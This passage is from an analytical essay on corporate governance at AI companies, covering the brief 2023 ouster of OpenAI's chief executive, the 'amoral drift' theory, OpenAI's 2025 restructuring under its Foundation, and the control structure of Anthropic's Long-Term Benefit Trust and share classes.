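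But a board without a chief executive also had practical reasons to look for new leaders. A safety dispute doesn't explain why Sutskever's memo was mainly about lying and office politics, or why he sided with Altman in the dispute over Toner's paper. WilmerHale, which had access to far more documents than the public, found that safety was not the reason. At the trial, Sutskever came closest to citing safety when he said that Altman's behavior did not help "any grand goal", including building safe AGI, the radio station 97.9 WEVE reported.

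Loss of trust in Altman's candour explains far more. It matches the board's statement at the time, WilmerHale's main finding and the testimony of three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him. It also accounts for most of the evidence on safety, because directors who cannot believe the chief executive's reports cannot tell whether the safety reviews are working. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept a false statement that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert, at $1,500 an hour, and was assuming the facts Musk's lawyers put to him, but his point about what a board needs still seems right.

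The departures from the board and the quarrel over Toner's paper explain the timing of Altman's firing better than distrust alone, since Sutskever had distrusted him for at least a year. A sincere loss of trust also does not prove that Altman lied. Much of the written case against him reached the directors through Murati and Sutskever, and the directors did not question the other people named in it before voting.

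People who disagree about Altman mostly agree that his dismissal lasted only five days because it was poorly executed. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the directors inexperienced, and added at the trial that they had received poor legal advice. He had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way". But the poor execution doesn't explain why the directors wanted Altman gone. Some of it followed from their distrust of him, since people who think a chief executive will talk his way out of trouble are unlikely to warn him.

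The directors no longer had that reason for secrecy once they had announced the dismissal. They could then have given Nadella and the staff a few examples, and the ones about Twitter and the Startup Fund would have taken two sentences to explain. It is hard to know whether this would have been enough, because Murati had herself supplied much of the evidence against Altman and still wanted him back.

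## Whether a mission can bind an AI company: the law and the record since 2023

Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him back, which looks less odd if employees with shares have their own reasons to side with a successful chief executive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, develops this into a general theory. Its main claim is that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards by taking power away from shareholders, although employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the companies had paid in shares, could do more to derail a safety mission.

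### The amoral drift argument

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, two professors who study corporate governance, use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. In their model, a company avoids some profitable but harmful practice, such as pollution. A bidder that plans to adopt the practice and earn more offers the shareholders a high price. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but takes the money, knowing that one vote won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to stay in control see this coming and adopt the harmful practice first. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

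Companies usually try to protect a mission by moving power from shareholders to the board, as OpenAI did with its charity and Anthropic with a trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why this may not be enough. An AI company needs skilled researchers and huge amounts of computing power, both of which are scarce. A start-up can rarely pay for them entirely in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in shares.

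The shares change what the recipients want. An employee on a plain salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, prefers a stable company. With a large stake in future profits, both gain from riskier and more profitable choices, just as investors do. Unlike ordinary investors, they can also cripple the company by leaving or withdrawing their services. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". A board with no duty to earn a profit may still have to give in to them, because without them it has no organisation left to carry out the mission.

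OpenAI fits this description well. During the crisis, its staff had a lucrative share sale at stake, and outside investors were considering valuing the company's shares at zero. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

One case can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is, or even that shares were the main cause at OpenAI. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's silence and fear for their jobs could all have led employees to sign the same letter. A similar dispute at a company whose staff held no shares would help separate these motives from the effect of shares. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about OpenAI, yet it also predicts that such governance tools "will continue to fail", which is more than one case can support.

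Their argument is still easier to test than Pistor's claim that capital usually wins, because they distinguish between owners. If they are right, investors who supply only money should matter less than those who can withhold something the company can't replace, as happened in November 2023.

The chapter suggests two remedies. The first is to tie share awards to safety, so that employees receive more shares after, say, three years if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had already drifted from the mission could manipulate the measure. The chapter therefore suggests having an outside body, like Anthropic's trust, judge whether the goals have been met. Three years is also too short if the danger appears much later, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait.

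The second remedy is to borrow from investors who care about the mission and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. The company would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes and give them a reason not to push for abandoning it. According to the chapter, the main obstacle was finding enough willing lenders, since private companies cannot appeal to ordinary savers. Anthropic has been able to raise money from them since it went public in November 2026, but it sold them ordinary shares. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is dangerous not to leave the problem to companies. Toner and McCauley had concluded much the same from their time on the board.

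### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would get a "significant" stake but, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), would stop overseeing the business. OpenAI argued that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of developing AGI.

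In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta that month, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable focus". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, credited OpenAI's change of plan to "prompting" by herself and Bonta. She had an interest in claiming credit, but she had been reviewing the plans since October 2024, and OpenAI completed the conversion only after both offices agreed not to object.

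That happened on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new company (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Microsoft received about 27% (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, 2025). Employees and other investors received the rest, a little under half.

The nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above the investors' caps for a share of the whole company. This is probably a good bargain if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because investors might never have reached their caps. But if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders imagined in 2019, the nonprofit may have given up a great deal.

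The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, not through its 26% stake. This stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets, according to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Foundation's board could give up this stock. It would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, but the memorandum does not expressly let the attorney general veto the change.

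On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, under which directors balance several interests and courts rarely second-guess the result. But somebody still has to decide which questions are about safety, and a director who wanted to release a model could describe delaying it as a commercial matter.

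The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of the company's directors.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit board did try in November 2023, which he overlooked, though the outcome rather supports him. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thought the settlement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worried about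 the overlap between the boards. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Delaware required that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Kolter was one, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined him in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI could have found someone less critical. Still, his influence depends mostly on the committee's powers, because two directors cannot outvote a larger board.

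### Why Musk v. Altman did not settle the matter

Musk lost his lawsuit in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the case produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

The ruling rested on a time limit, so it didn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promises. The court also didn't need to decide how much profit-making a charity's mission allows, which is the question that would matter most to other AI companies.

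*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that usually only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. OpenAI's directors are unlikely to sue themselves, which leaves the attorneys general, who chose to negotiate conditions. California can take a dispute over its memorandum to court, and it now has specific promises to enforce as well as a broad charitable purpose.

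### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for years but has no charity above it. It relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since appointed their successors by majority vote after notifying a board committee. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, even though Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

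The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The other voting rights depend on the class of share, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the final prospectus set out:

| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | No |
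| A | Public investors, among others | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to the prospectus, public investors therefore "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes (quoted in Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither has a general vote.

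This is a strong defence against the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still lose a general vote to the founders and would have no say over the Trust's four directors. The founders' extra votes end once fewer than three of them remain in their joint company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a new majority of shareholders could not replace all the directors at once.

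It is harder to tell how strong the Trust is against insiders, because the agreement that governs it is not public. Before the share sale, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a user called loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter and supposed that it must be in the unpublished agreement. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. If he is right, the insiders the law review warned about are the people best placed to overrule it.

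There is also little to stop the trustees from being too lenient. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and certain long-standing stockholders can sue them. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

### A board that wants to delay a model

Suppose each company has a new model ready to sell, and some directors want to delay its release for six months because tests suggest it would help criminals attack computer networks.

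At OpenAI, an internal group would assess a model's risks and advise on safeguards, and Altman or someone he designated would decide whether the model was safe enough to release. If he said yes, the Safety and Security Committee could still stop the release. Neither he nor the company's shareholders could vote the committee out. The Foundation's board presumably could, since it set the committee up. California's memorandum requires notice of a material change to the committee's powers but doesn't mention a change of members. The most likely way around a delay by the committee is therefore through the Foundation's other directors, many of whom also sit on the company's board.

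If the company's own board wanted the delay, the Foundation could replace those directors, but investors could not. Investors would also have a weak case in court, because the directors must disregard shareholders' profits when deciding on safety.

It is less clear whether such a release decision would go to the board at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring it. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust itself has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its four directors could outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not remove those four in an ordinary shareholder vote, though they might be able to with the employees' help if Mowshowitz's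 reading is correct. The trustees could also replace their own directors if they thought the delay was a mistake.

Anthropic's directors would have to balance safety against shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. This gives Anthropic's directors more room to approve a risky release, but they could also justify a delay. The founders' letter to investors reserves the right to move more slowly for safety, and gives the example of a model that Anthropic at first withheld from wide release because of its hacking abilities. The founders supported that delay, so it does not show what would happen if the Trust's directors wanted a delay and the founders did not.

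Suppliers could put pressure on either company without having a vote. In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide cloud computing (Fortune, 2025), so OpenAI can now use other providers if the two fall out. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a long delay would make those services harder to pay for.

Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year from the end of September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from share sales, so a six-month delay to one model should not leave it unable to pay. A longer delay could be more serious. Some of its suppliers' financing depends on conditions or milestones, and Zinner notes that their contracts govern what happens if Anthropic does not pay rent. He found no evidence that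 any supplier had used its rights under these contracts to put pressure on the company.

Employees at both companies could still leave en masse, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. No share class or safety committee can make researchers stay, and rival laboratories would be glad to hire them. But they might not leave over a delay. OpenAI's staff were defending a popular chief executive against directors who would not explain themselves, whereas many researchers might support a board that published alarming test results.
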